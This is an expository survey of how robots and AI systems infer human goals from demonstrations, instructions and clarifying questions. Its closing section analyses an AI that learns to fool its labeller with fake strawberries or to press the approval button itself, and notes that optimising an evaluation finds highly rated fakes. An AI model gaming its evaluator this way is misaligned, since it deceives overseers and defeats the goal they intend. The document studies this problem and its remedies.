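Errors with a shared cause are a practical problem for learning from demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* notes that standard IRL uses a single observation model for all demonstrations and treats them as equally informative. People who demonstrate without guidance may neglect the same aspect of the task each time. The paper's method therefore uses separate settings for demonstrations people give before and after the robot directs their attention to what they neglected.

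Written rewards raise the same issue. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan had people write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then multiplied the evidence from all of them, assuming the functions were independent given the true reward. This took people 51.4% less time on average than writing one function for all the environments, and the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible was 69.8% smaller. In the study's grid worlds, though, participants were shown the correct path and asked to write a function that would produce it. They could get the numbers wrong but could hardly be wrong about the goal, so the study doesn't show what happens when one misunderstanding affects every function.

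The vial case uses the same rule with different numbers. Nurses want insulin chilled more often than saline, so let the prior odds be 9 to 1 for insulin. The vials look alike, so a nurse who wants the insulin cold picks up saline by mistake 10% of the time, and one who wants the saline cold picks it up 95% of the time. The behaviour favours saline by 9.5 to 1. A nurse who wants insulin chilled writes "insulin" with a probability of 0.99, and one who wants saline chilled writes it with a probability of 0.02. The odds for insulin are:

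9 × (1 ÷ 9.5) × (0.99 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 47 to 1

That leaves a probability of about 2% that the nurse wants the saline vials in the fridge. The same rule therefore favours the demonstration in the storeroom and the written description at the fridge. The table swaps the error rates between the two cases to show how far this difference depends on them. It counts the worker's three lifts as one observation and gives all odds in favour of the demonstrated target, which is the orange crate in the storeroom and the saline at the fridge.

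| Case | Prior odds | Factor for the demonstration | Factor for the word | Probability of the demonstrated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates | 1 | 19 | 1/9 | 68% |
| Vials | 1/9 | 9.5 | 1/49.5 | 2% |
| Crates with the vials' error rates | 1 | 9.5 | 1/49.5 | 16% |
| Vials with the crates' error rates | 1/9 | 19 | 1/9 | 19% |

The robot would shelve the red crate if it used the vials' error rates. It would still chill the insulin if it used the crates' error rates, but only because of the prior. Bayes' rule combines these assumptions correctly but doesn't supply them, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the robot can't get them from behaviour alone. It needs other sources, such as records of how often nurses mix up vials.

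The choice of hypotheses matters before anyone sets the numbers. In one sense, the nurse intended to put those three vials in the fridge, so if a robot listed "chill these vials" as a possible goal, that goal would explain the behaviour perfectly. The calculation gives the right answer because it compares hypotheses about what the nurse wants kept cold, which is the purpose behind the action. It also assumes that the person has a settled intention, but the worker has never thought about the orange toolboxes and may have no intention about them.

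### Systems that combine words and actions

Some working systems use essentially this calculation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for a puzzle in which a person has to reach a gem behind locked doors. When the person says, "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are several red keys, the assistant takes each gem the person might want and multiplies the probability of the person's movements by the probability of the sentence, which it estimates with a language model. It then fetches the key most likely to help, whereas a literal assistant might bring a red key that opens nothing useful. The combined method identified goals more accurately than methods that used only the words or only the actions, and its judgements were close to those of human raters.

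Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that an assistant can easily make the mistake of counting its own behaviour as evidence in such a calculation. It can then conclude that the person doesn't need help because the assistant itself has been standing still. A robot that has already shelved the orange crate likewise shouldn't count that as a further sign that the worker wanted it there.

In the key puzzle, the words are ambiguous but true. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, came across some real contradictions. Their system learns from a person who corrects a robot or a simulated car by moving it and speaking at the same time. It updates the weight on each feature like this:

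new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) ÷ (Λ × σ² + 1)

- ΔΦ is how much the physical correction changed the feature.
- μ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the sentence.
- σ² is the uncertainty about that inference.
- Λ is the resistance to changing the old weight, which is lower for features the sentence concerns.

Suppose somebody says "Stay away" while steering towards an obstacle. To illustrate with invented numbers, the sentence suggests raising the weight on distance from the obstacle by 3, the steering reduces the distance by 1, and Λ is 1. The weight then rises by about 2.3 if σ² is 0.2, because the words have more influence, but falls by about 0.3 if σ² is 5, because the steering does.

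One participant in the user study did this, and according to Abi Nader and colleagues, the update prevented the wrong change in reward that steering alone would usually have caused. Another said "coin" instead of "cone". The system worked out what the person meant because the road had a cone on it and no coin, much as a robot can in a storeroom without a red crate. The 15 non-experts in the driving simulator taught the car more accurately with the combined method than with steering or words alone. But the evidence on contradictions is two anecdotes, and Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the system handles contradictory input.

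The uncertainty in the formula mainly reflects how precisely the sentence specifies a change, not how likely the speaker is to have used the wrong word. "Stay away" is vague, so it gets less influence, but "the red crate" is specific. A system like this might therefore give more weight to the worker's mistake than to a vague but accurate instruction, unless the language model detected the mistake from the physical context it also receives.

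### Masked IRL

Another approach, Masked IRL, which Hwang and colleagues introduced in November 2025, uses the instruction to identify which features matter and the demonstrations to infer what the person wants done about them. It also uses the demonstrations to complete vague instructions.

Hwang and colleagues tested it on the robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop and a person. The robot represents each moment as a list of 19 numbers. Twelve describe the gripper's position and rotation, three the person's position, three the laptop's position, and one the table's height. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0), and these marks form the mask, m. For "Stay away from the laptop", the positions of the gripper and the laptop are relevant.

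Training then penalises the reward model if it responds to irrelevant numbers:

masking loss = average of Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|

Here r(s) is the reward for a moment *s* given the instruction, and the sum covers the moments of a demonstration and all 19 numbers. The training program adds random noise to one number at a time. Any resulting change in the reward adds to the penalty only if the number is irrelevant, because 1 − mⱼ is 0 for relevant numbers. The full objective adds this penalty, multiplied by a constant, to the usual maximum-entropy IRL loss, which is lower when the model makes the demonstrations more probable.

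A simpler method would delete the irrelevant numbers. But if the language model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward model couldn't use it at all. A penalty only discourages the reward model from using that number, so it can still learn to use it if the demonstrations provide strong evidence that it matters. In the experiments, deletion worked well with perfect masks and poorly with the language model's masks, while the penalty worked with both.

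Hwang and colleagues drew simulated users from the 242 possible preferences and measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

The researchers then made the instructions vague by removing either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). A language model compared each demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and wrote a fuller instruction to explain the difference. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Of the numbers that the resulting masks marked as relevant, 71% were relevant, compared with 53% for the vague instructions and 79% for clear ones. On preferences it hadn't trained on, Masked IRL with the fuller instructions did 21.4% better than the earlier method with the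 vague ones. This figure may be slightly high, because the researchers ran the rewriting step five times and trained on the most accurate set. The test also covered only six preferences, each about a single object.

In the real-robot test, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Error was how far the chosen path fell short of the best one available. Masked IRL's error was 44.8% lower than the earlier method's when it used the language model's masks, and 59.4% lower when it used perfect masks.

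None of these tests included a false instruction. In simulation, a program wrote each instruction from the user's true preference and made the vague ones by leaving words out. The prompt for completing instructions requires the language model to keep the original wording. The model can turn "Stay away" into "Stay away from the laptop". But if a user said "person" and meant the laptop, the method has no step for replacing the word. The mask would then mark the person as relevant and the laptop as irrelevant, and the penalty would discourage the reward model from using the one object that explains the path.

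The worker's mistake is less damaging to this method. Although "red" is the wrong colour, a mask based on it would still correctly direct the robot to pay attention to colour.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from the same laboratory, presents FLEX, a method that uses spoken corrections only to decide which features matter, and demonstrations to set their weights. If the user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add the laptop to the robot's list of features, broaden that feature to all electronics, and remove a bowl that turns out to be irrelevant. Each kind of edit corrects a different fault in the list. An earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1 when the task required nothing else, but 0.59 when it required broadening an existing feature.

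In the storeroom, a robot that divided the work this way would do well. It would learn from the worker's sentence that colour matters, and from the three lifts which colour. With the vials, it would probably fail. It would learn from the word "insulin" that the contents matter, and from the three vials of saline that it should chill saline. It would therefore follow the demonstration on the one point where the two sources conflict. A robot that multiplies the odds can still follow the note if it has good reason to think nurses pick up the wrong vial more often than they write the wrong name.

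## The view that disagreement calls for uncertainty and questions

Multiplying odds always produces an answer, even when the evidence suggests that the odds themselves are wrong. In the first storeroom calculation, a worker who wanted the orange crate shelved would lift it 90% of the time and write "red" 5% of the time, so they would do both only 4.5% of the time. A worker who wanted the red crate shelved would do both 0.9% of the time. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these figures, 5 to 1, so it would give the same answer if both were a million times smaller.

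If a robot sees something it thought unlikely under every goal it had considered, it has some reason to doubt its assumptions. Perhaps the worker wants both crates on the shelf and was writing down the next job, a possibility the robot never listed.

### How combining evidence can hide a conflict

The problem is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose one source of evidence puts the weight of some feature at +5 and another puts it at −5. The robot assumes that each source's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. If the robot starts with no opinion, Bayes' rule gives:

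combined estimate = (5 − 5) ÷ 2 = 0

combined standard deviation = √(1 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.71

The robot is now more confident than it would be with either source alone, and it concludes that the person hardly cares about the feature. The values +5 and −5 are each about seven standard deviations from its combined estimate, so it all but rules out both. The standard deviation would also have been 0.71 if the sources had agreed on +5, because it depends only on the errors the robot assumed and not on how far apart the estimates are.

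By the robot's own assumptions, there is less than a one in a hundred billion chance that two estimates of the same weight would differ by 10 or more. It is far more likely that one of the sources is broken. The robot can allow for that in advance, for example by giving each source a 1% chance of being broken. If it also assumes that the true weight and a broken source's estimate could each be anything from −10 to +10, Bayes' rule puts nearly half the probability close to +5, nearly half close to −5, and almost none near 0.

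That is a much better summary of the evidence, but the robot still has to guess how its sources go wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that more realistic assumptions help, but they look for a method of combining evidence that still works when those assumptions are false.

### What a useful range of rewards would contain

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but she almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. A system that learned only from her words would be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learned only from her choices would be confident that she prefers cake. The researchers want the system to stay uncertain and consider a wider range of reward functions than either source supports.

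The range can't be so wide that the robot never does anything. Nobody wants a household robot that has to learn how they would like their walls painted before it will bake. The robot has to earn what reward it can now, keep learning, and avoid destroying options it may need later. With those aims in mind, Krasheninnikov and colleagues list four things that the range of reward functions should ideally satisfy:

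- It includes every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case the sources are wrong about different features.
- It includes all the trade-offs that lie between those of the two sources.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the range lead to it too.
- The behaviours that the two sources lead to turn up about equally often, so that a source doesn't win merely because its numbers are larger.

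These requirements conflict. The more the robot relies on what the sources agree about, the less protection it has if they are both wrong.

### Booking Alice's flight

The requirement about trade-offs comes from the flight example, in which Alice's words implied weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, but her habits implied −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The choice of flight depends only on the ratio of the hourly weight to the dollar weight, which is the number of dollars she would pay to save an hour.

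| Alice would pay this much to save an hour | Best flight |
|---|---|
| less than $0.25 | $1, nine hours |
| $0.25 to $1.33 | $2, five hours |
| $1.33 to $3 | $6, two hours |
| more than $3 | $9, one hour |

Her words imply that an hour is worth $9 to her and her habits imply about 11 cents, so each of the four flights is best for some value in between. Averaging the weights gives −5 per dollar and −5 per hour, which makes an hour worth $1. With these weights, the $2, five-hour flight scores −35 and the next best scores −40, so the assistant books a flight that isn't the best under either her words or her habits.

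This is a reasonable hedge. The five-hour flight is 29 points worse than the best one judged by her words and 5 points worse judged by her habits, whereas booking the wrong extreme would be 64 points worse. But nothing Alice said or did suggests that she values an hour at a dollar, and an assistant that averaged would have no reason to check. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should treat all four flights as possible and check with her before it books. It could ask how much she would pay to save an hour.

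Averaging can also lose something the sources have in common. Krasheninnikov and colleagues construct a case in which both sources lead to outcomes with a certain feature, but the averaged reward leads to an outcome without it. Similarly, the cheapest flight and the shortest flight might both land at the right airport, while a flight chosen as a compromise between price and length lands at another.

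### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their alternative to averaging, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of weights. Like inverse reward design, it assumes that a reward function leads to good behaviour in the setting it was meant for, but it lets the two reward functions be right about two different tasks. For toast and cake, it works like this:

1. Draw a random fraction *b* between 0 and 1.
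2. Simulate a batch of trajectories. Each one has a probability *b* of coming from an agent that pursues the toast reward, and otherwise comes from an agent that pursues the cake reward.
3. Run maximum-entropy IRL on the whole batch, as if one person had produced it, and keep the reward function it infers as a candidate.
4. Repeat with a new *b* until there are enough candidates to represent the range.

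Since maximum-entropy IRL matches average feature totals, a batch in which 70% of the trajectories make toast and 30% make cake gives a candidate whose agent does the same on average:

F(candidate) = *b* × F(toast) + (1 − *b*) × F(cake)

F is the list of average feature totals, and *b* is the share of toast in the batch. The equation guarantees that, whatever Alice really wants, following any of the candidates does at least as well on average as following the worse of the two sources. This is because her true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so the value of a candidate's behaviour to her is a mixture of the values of toast and cake. If she would get 10 from toast and 4 from cake, the candidate with 70% toast gives her 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and no candidate can give her less than 4.

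Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound for a method that combines rewards, but it is modest. In the vial case, the worse source leads to cold saline and warm insulin, and the guarantee permits that result. The guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the simulated agents acted.

MIRD would not find Alice's compromise flight either. The price and hours add up to 10 for both of the flights her words and habits select, so any mixture of them also averages 10. The other two flights add up to 7 and 8, so an agent can match an average of 10 only by avoiding them. MIRD would keep the one-hour and nine-hour flights as options and practically exclude the other two.

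A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", lets each source be wrong about each feature separately. Before simulating an agent, it takes the weight on price from one source and the weight on hours from the same source or the other. That gives four combinations, two of which (−1 and −1, and −9 and −9) select the five-hour flight. The variant is more cautious, but the number of combinations doubles with each feature, so 20 features would give more than a million. It also loses the guarantee, because a mixed set of weights can lead to a worse outcome than either source's own weights would.

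### Making dough and stopping

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried these methods in a simulated kitchen on a small grid. An agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into a cake or avocado toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. If one reward function gives reward only for toast and the other only for cake, the agent should make dough, which is needed for both, and then stop until it knows more.

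To get this behaviour, they adapted an existing method for limiting an agent's side effects. The agent takes whichever action has the highest value of:

Q(s, a) − λ × average of max(Q_r(s, nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. Q_r is the same quantity according to one candidate reward function *r*, and the average is over all the candidates. The second term is a penalty for how much expected reward the action would lose under the candidates, compared with doing nothing, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. Baking the cake uses up the dough, which lowers Q_r for the candidates that reward making toast and so raises the penalty. Earlier work subtracted such a penalty from the reward when planning, which discouraged any plan with large effects. This version applies it only when choosing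 the next action, so the agent can start on such a plan and pause at the step that would close off an option.

In one test, the researchers fixed the weight on toast at 1 in one reward function and varied the weight on cake in the other from 0.01 to 0.7. An agent that added the two functions always made toast, because toast had the larger weight. Toast overrode cake least often under MIRD and MIRD-IF, but these methods sometimes led the agent to do nothing. When every trajectory in a batch ends in toast, IRL may infer that the person dislikes cake and dough, and the agent then avoids making the dough that toast requires.

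In another test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. With MIRD the agent made dough, since an agent following either source alone would never make pasta. With MIRD-IF it left the flour alone, since pasta is best if both sources are wrong about their favourites. Which choice is right depends on how far one trusts the sources, and the agent cannot determine that from anything in the kitchen.

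The ordinary Bayesian combination also failed at a much easier task. Both sources gave cake a positive weight, 1 in one case and about 0.1 in the other, but the agent didn't bake one, though it did under all the other methods. The combined weight was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies a chance of about 22% that the person dislikes cake. The standard deviation is too large here, although the same value was far too small when the weights were +5 and −5.

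This evidence is limited. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used one toy kitchen, two sources at a time, reward functions that add up weighted features, and five runs of each test. Their agent knew exactly what every action would do. Each candidate requires its own run of IRL, which may take too much computation outside a toy world. Their argument relies on the agent being able to find out more, but they left active learning, including asking the person questions, for later work.

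In both invented cases, as with the dough, the robot can do something that suits either reading of its objective. In the storeroom with two crates, it can clear a space on the top shelf, which is useful whichever crate goes there. With the vials, it can put both the saline and the insulin in the fridge if there is room.

### When a question is worth its cost

Stopping is useful only if the robot then learns something, and the quickest way to learn is usually to ask. A question is worth asking if:

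(chance of error now − chance of error after the answer) × cost of the error > cost of the interruption

If the robot can undo a mistake, the mistake wastes only the time it takes to undo it.

Suppose that swapping the crates would take two minutes and answering a question would take the worker half a minute. With odds of 19 to 9 for the orange crate, the chance of error is 32%, so acting without asking would waste 0.64 minutes on average. That is slightly more than half a minute, so asking would be worthwhile if the answer were certain to be right. With odds of 19 to 1, the expected waste is only 0.1 minutes, and the robot should shelve the orange crate without asking. If the crates were going onto a lorry instead of a shelf, a mistake might waste a day, and the robot should ask in both situations.

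The vials are less straightforward. The earlier calculation put the probability that the nurse wants the saline chilled at 2%. Chilling the insulin would do no harm even if it turned out to be wrong, so the robot shouldn't let the insulin get warm while it waits for an answer. But the same calculation implies that the nurse probably believes three vials of saline are insulin, and may inject a patient from one of them. Putting the right vials in the fridge doesn't prevent that, so the robot should move the insulin and then tell the nurse straight away, even though it is nearly certain what the nurse wants.

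### Whether language models ask

Language models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. An example of this kind of ambiguity is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less when given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

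The gap comes partly from the test. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would have recognised 100% of the ambiguous ones. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but nothing newer, were also old by the time the study appeared. Still, the gap is so large that calling too many questions ambiguous is unlikely to explain all of it. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models for answers people find helpful and gives them little reason to reveal doubt.

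Newer models do badly with robot instructions too. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* tested models on 1,250 photographs of real scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, questioning or declining 39.0% of them, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, did so for 16.5%. Prompting raised the robotics model's score to 93.6%, which suggests it could identify most of the problems but didn't look for them unless prompted. Because the test included only instructions that a robot should question or decline, it doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a robot refuse good ones.

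An AI can be too cautious. In *VLN-NF*, just giving a navigating robot the option of reporting "not found" could make it stop searching too early.

### Whether robots stop

The models in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* write plans in words. Questioning an instruction is harder for robot policies that turn instructions directly into movements, because many of them cannot reply. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight of these policies in simulation on instructions with a false or impossible premise. To compare the movements, they paired each run with another in which the same policy began from the same starting point but received a valid instruction.

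All eight policies completed the original task less often when the premise was false, but most still completed it more than half the time. π0.5's completion rate fell from 94.5% to 77.2%. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the policies still completed the original task 64.3% of the time on average. That can be the right response, since a robot in a storeroom with no red crate should shelve the orange one. But the policies also completed the original task in nearly half of the runs where the instruction was physically impossible to follow.

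A policy that fails on a bad instruction hasn't necessarily refused it. Hou and colleagues looked only at failures on tasks that the policy could do with a valid instruction. Its first 20 movements usually stayed close to those of the successful run, and it often headed for the same object and went wrong later. They call this "failed persistence", and because of it, a low success rate on bad instructions is poor evidence of good judgement.

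Prompting the policies to check the premise first didn't reliably help. With that prompt, π0-FAST completed 20.8 percentage points fewer of the tasks with a false premise, but also 38.8 points fewer of the valid ones. The prompt seems to have impaired the policy's performance overall rather than helped it detect false premises.

Training works better, at least in simple scenes. In *Do What?* (2025), Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues trained a robot policy on a mix of valid and false instructions, with 800 episodes for each of nine simulated tasks. Some false instructions named a plausible object that was absent. For example, if the policy was told to close a blue safe when the scene contained only a jar, it should reply that it can't see a safe and ask, "Do you mean jar?" Other instructions were absurd, such as an order to open an elephant, and the policy should respond to these by ending the exchange.

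The researchers tested the new policy on 25 episodes of each task. It caught every instruction that named a plausible but absent object, and between 80% and 100% of the absurd ones, depending on the task. An otherwise similar policy trained only on valid instructions caught none. The training did no measurable harm to performance on valid tasks. The new policy completed 42.67% of them and the old one 38.67%, a difference within the margin of error.

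Hsieh and colleagues note that their scenes contained few distracting objects and their instructions were short. A larger limitation for the two invented cases is that the policy compares the instruction only with the visible scene. It would probably ask a good question in the storeroom without a red crate, but it would miss the conflict if a red crate were there. It would also miss the nurse's mistake.

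### What to ask

*Do What?* scores a clarification by whether the policy names the right object, but a person also has to be able to answer the robot's question. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) choose questions by information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty. If there are four books, each a different colour, and two are large and two small, asking about colour will identify the book, while asking about size will only halve the list. When several questions would be equally informative, their robot asks about the property people find easiest to remember, which they established by having 1,200 people look at objects and rank their features. A typical question is "Which book would you like, the red, orange, or white one?"

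In tests on 120 scenes, the method identified the target 88.5% of the time. Other recent systems also ask before acting. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a robot, tested on 11 real-world tasks, that holds a short dialogue when an instruction is ambiguous. The user study in *CLARA* (2026) found that clarifying questions brought a system's results closer to what people intended, while models without such guidance were overconfident in interpreting vague commands. In all of this work, the main difficulty is that the person has said too little. If the person has said something false, their answer to a clarifying question may be unreliable.

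Terashima and colleagues criticise an earlier method, KnowNo, for assuming that people always answer correctly. KnowNo uses a statistical procedure to choose a set of actions that should include the right one with a chosen level of confidence, and has the robot ask for help if the set contains more than one. In the storeroom, this might well lead to a question at the right moment, but asking wouldn't help much if the worker just repeated that they wanted the red one.

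The robot can easily draw the wrong conclusion from that reply. Before the reply, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the orange crate. If the robot treats the reply as independent evidence, it will divide the odds by 9 again, get 19 to 81, and shelve the red crate. But whatever made the worker write "red" will probably make the worker say it too. Suppose a worker who wants the orange crate but wrote "red" repeats the mistake 80% of the time, and one who wants the red crate says "red" 99% of the time. The reply then multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.99, which leaves them at about 1.7 to 1 in favour of orange.

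A better question avoids the word in doubt. A method that prefers memorable features might well ask, "The red one or the orange one?", which is the worst question for somebody who calls orange things red. The robot should point at each crate in turn, or show the worker a picture of both. If workers then choose the wrong crate 2% of the time, choosing the orange one multiplies the odds that it is the intended crate by 49, to about 103 to 1. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) builds part of this into its system by instructing the language model that writes the robot's questions to present the available options clearly.

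Pointing at the three vials wouldn't help, because the nurse would still take them for insulin and say yes. The nurse would also say yes to "Do you want the insulin in the fridge?" without learning anything about the vials. The robot needs to tell the nurse that the labels on these three vials read "saline" and that the insulin is on the counter. To do that, it has to have read the labels, which may mean moving first to get a better view. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a robot that looks at the scene from other positions when it can't see enough. If it is still unsure what the person wants, it asks a question that uses the names and labels it has read.

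Even a good answer helps only if it changes what the robot does. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested whether robot policies could use spoken-style corrections after a failure. Letting the policy try again rescued more failed attempts than correcting it did, and for the general-purpose policies, corrections did no clearly better than corrections that meant the opposite. These corrections were about how to carry out a movement, and a policy may be better at using an answer about which crate to lift. Still, the result suggests that some robots would gain little from asking.

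A robot that asks questions still needs the other three views, because an answer in words is another description and a pointed finger is another demonstration. The robot has to decide how much to trust each and what could make both wrong at once. But asking lets it choose what evidence it gets. It can look for a question that a confused worker and a clear-headed one would answer differently. If the worker says "red" while pointing at the orange crate every time, the robot can begin to learn how this worker uses the word.

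## Whether mistaken labels teach the object or the labeller's habits

If a robot learns that one worker calls orange things "red", it will understand that worker better, but it could also mistake the worker's habit for part of the goal. When a labeller keeps making the same mistake about strawberries, "what this person calls a strawberry" predicts the labels better than "strawberry" does. A system that looks for the best predictor can then learn the wrong concept.

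### From the strawberry to the button

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines people training a powerful AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its camera. One person puts various objects on the pedestal. Another, the labeller, watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. After training, the AI has to supply its own objects, and its designers hope it will supply strawberries.

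Each press comes at the end of a chain of causes:

strawberry farm → strawberry → someone puts it on the pedestal → the labeller sees it → she judges that it is a strawberry → she presses the button

The designers mean strawberries, but the AI learns only which scenes led the labeller to press the button. Several other concepts fit this data, such as things from strawberry farms, things the labeller takes for strawberries, and anything that ends with the button being pressed. An AI trying to convince the labeller that she was seeing a strawberry could make a realistic plastic one, and an AI trying to get the button pressed could build a robot to press it.

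When the worker pointed at a crate and said "dax", the possible meanings all fitted equally well. With the button, some wrong concepts fit better than the right one. Being a strawberry is one of the causes of a press, so a concept close to the button can account for everything earlier in the causal chain, while a concept close to the strawberry can't account for what happens later. In Yudkowsky's example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and marks a scarf as a strawberry. No fact about strawberries explains that label, but an AI could learn that presses are more likely when there is a banana peel on the floor.

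The problem may also appear only after the AI is in use, if that is when it works out the labeller's psychology. If it understands strawberries during training but doesn't yet understand people, "strawberry" will be the best predictor of the labels that it can find, and it will pass its tests.

### What the mistakes cost in bits

Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that the labeller judges 1,000 scenes and gets 990 right. Each of the other 10 contains a plastic strawberry that she takes for a real one. The learner compares two theories of her labels:

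- **Object theory:** She marks real strawberries, with 1% random noise.
- **Appearance theory:** She marks whatever looks like a strawberry to her.

Bits measure how badly a theory predicts. If a theory gave a label a probability of *p*, that label costs log₂(1 ÷ *p*) bits. A label the theory was sure of costs nothing, and one it thought as likely as a coin toss costs 1 bit. The object theory gives each mistake a probability of 0.01 and each correct label 0.99, so the total is:

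10 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.01) + 990 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 66.4 + 14.4 ≈ 81 bits

The appearance theory predicts every label and needs 0 bits. Each bit doubles the Bayes factor, so the labels favour the appearance theory by about 2 × 10²⁴ to 1.

A preference for simple theories could favour the object theory for a while, since the appearance theory has to describe the labeller's eyesight and judgement as well as strawberries. If that takes an extra 500 bits, the object theory is still well ahead after 1,000 scenes. But the appearance theory needs those 500 bits only once, while the object theory needs another 81 bits for the mistakes in every 1,000 scenes. The appearance theory overtakes it after about 6,200 scenes and is some 300 bits ahead after 10,000. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore makes the learner more confident in the wrong theory.

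Random slips don't have this effect. Suppose there are no plastic strawberries, and the labeller gives 10 wrong answers for no reason the learner could detect. The appearance theory can't predict those slips, so it too must allow for 1% noise.

| Theory | Cost with ten plastic strawberries | Cost with ten random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Real strawberry, with 1% noise | 81 bits | 81 bits |
| Whatever looks like a strawberry to the labeller | 0 bits | 81 bits |

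Whether the AI learns the wrong thing depends on whether it can predict the labeller's errors, which depends partly on what it can observe. Her accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because she is wrong 1% of the time in both columns. The slip on the banana peel is random to an AI that sees only the pedestal, but it becomes systematic if the AI can also see the floor.

A third theory predicts the labels just as well as the appearance theory: the labeller is trying to mark real strawberries, but plastic ones fool her. It also requires 0 bits. The two theories predict the same behaviour and differ only in the goal they attribute to her, so more labels of this kind can't distinguish them. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about goals and planners. The labels give the learner reason to include the labeller in its explanation, but it doesn't have to adopt her mistakes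 as its goal.

### Keeping the labeller out of the goal

One remedy Yudkowsky considers is to have the AI stay close to the cases people labelled as good. If people always got the strawberry from a supermarket, the AI would get the same brand from the same supermarket. This rules out the robot that runs to the button, which resembles nothing in the training data. It helps less with plastic strawberries if ten of them were labelled as good. It also prevents the AI from finding better ways to do the job, and people often use an AI to find them.

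Adding another person with a button to override fakes doesn't solve the problem either, because a sufficiently capable AI could model that person and fool them too.

The AI could instead ask whether people meant strawberries or things that make people think of strawberries. Yudkowsky stresses that it would have to ask in words, or by describing an imaginary case in detail, rather than by experiment. Any experiment whose result comes through the button will favour concepts close to the button. If the AI puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, the labeller will press the button, which seems to confirm that plastic strawberries count. If the AI presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, the result supports the theory that only the button matters.

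A question in words can include a fact that the labeller didn't have when she pressed the button. She can say no to "Would you want a plastic copy that you couldn't tell from a real strawberry?" even though she would have pressed the button on seeing one. This is the same test as asking whether the nurse would still want the vials chilled after learning that they contain saline. The AI must be able to describe the difference and must be trying to find out the answer, because an AI that already wanted the labeller's approval could word the question to get it.

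The most direct remedy is to bar the learner from modelling the labeller. The designers would have it look for a simple relation between the object and the label, and forbid explanations that involve the labeller's mind or the force on the button. Yudkowsky thought that machine learning could make a start on this, but he worried that the AI would still model the labeller indirectly. It might define a strawberry by a very long list of shades, textures and seed spacings that happen to convince this labeller. Such a list would contain a model of her without mentioning her, and it would save the same 81 bits. The designers could stop the concept from growing more complex once the AI had learned it well enough, but they would have to judge when that was.

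Another of his suggestions fits the calculation better. The algorithm could keep everything it learns about the labeller in its model of her, separate from its concept of a strawberry. It could then explain the plastic strawberries as her mistakes, without using extra bits, and still aim for real ones. In effect, the designers would be supplying an observation model and specifying which part of the explanation is the goal. They would also have to limit which mistakes the AI can attribute to her, or it could dismiss any inconvenient label.

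### Why not aim at the evaluation?

Some designers might be happy with the appearance theory. People's evaluations are often all that a training process can measure, and sometimes a person's reaction is the goal, as with a joke. The labeller was also right about 99% of the scenes.

But that figure applies only to the objects that somebody happened to put on the pedestal. An AI that aims at her evaluation will search for the objects she would rate highest. Suppose she scores objects out of 100, the best real strawberry gets 95, and one possible design in a million is a painted fake that gets 100. If she rates 1,000 random designs, she probably won't see such a fake. An AI that compares a billion designs will find about a thousand of them, all rated above the best real strawberry. So the more designs the AI compares, the less reliably her past accuracy predicts whether its top choice is a real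 strawberry.

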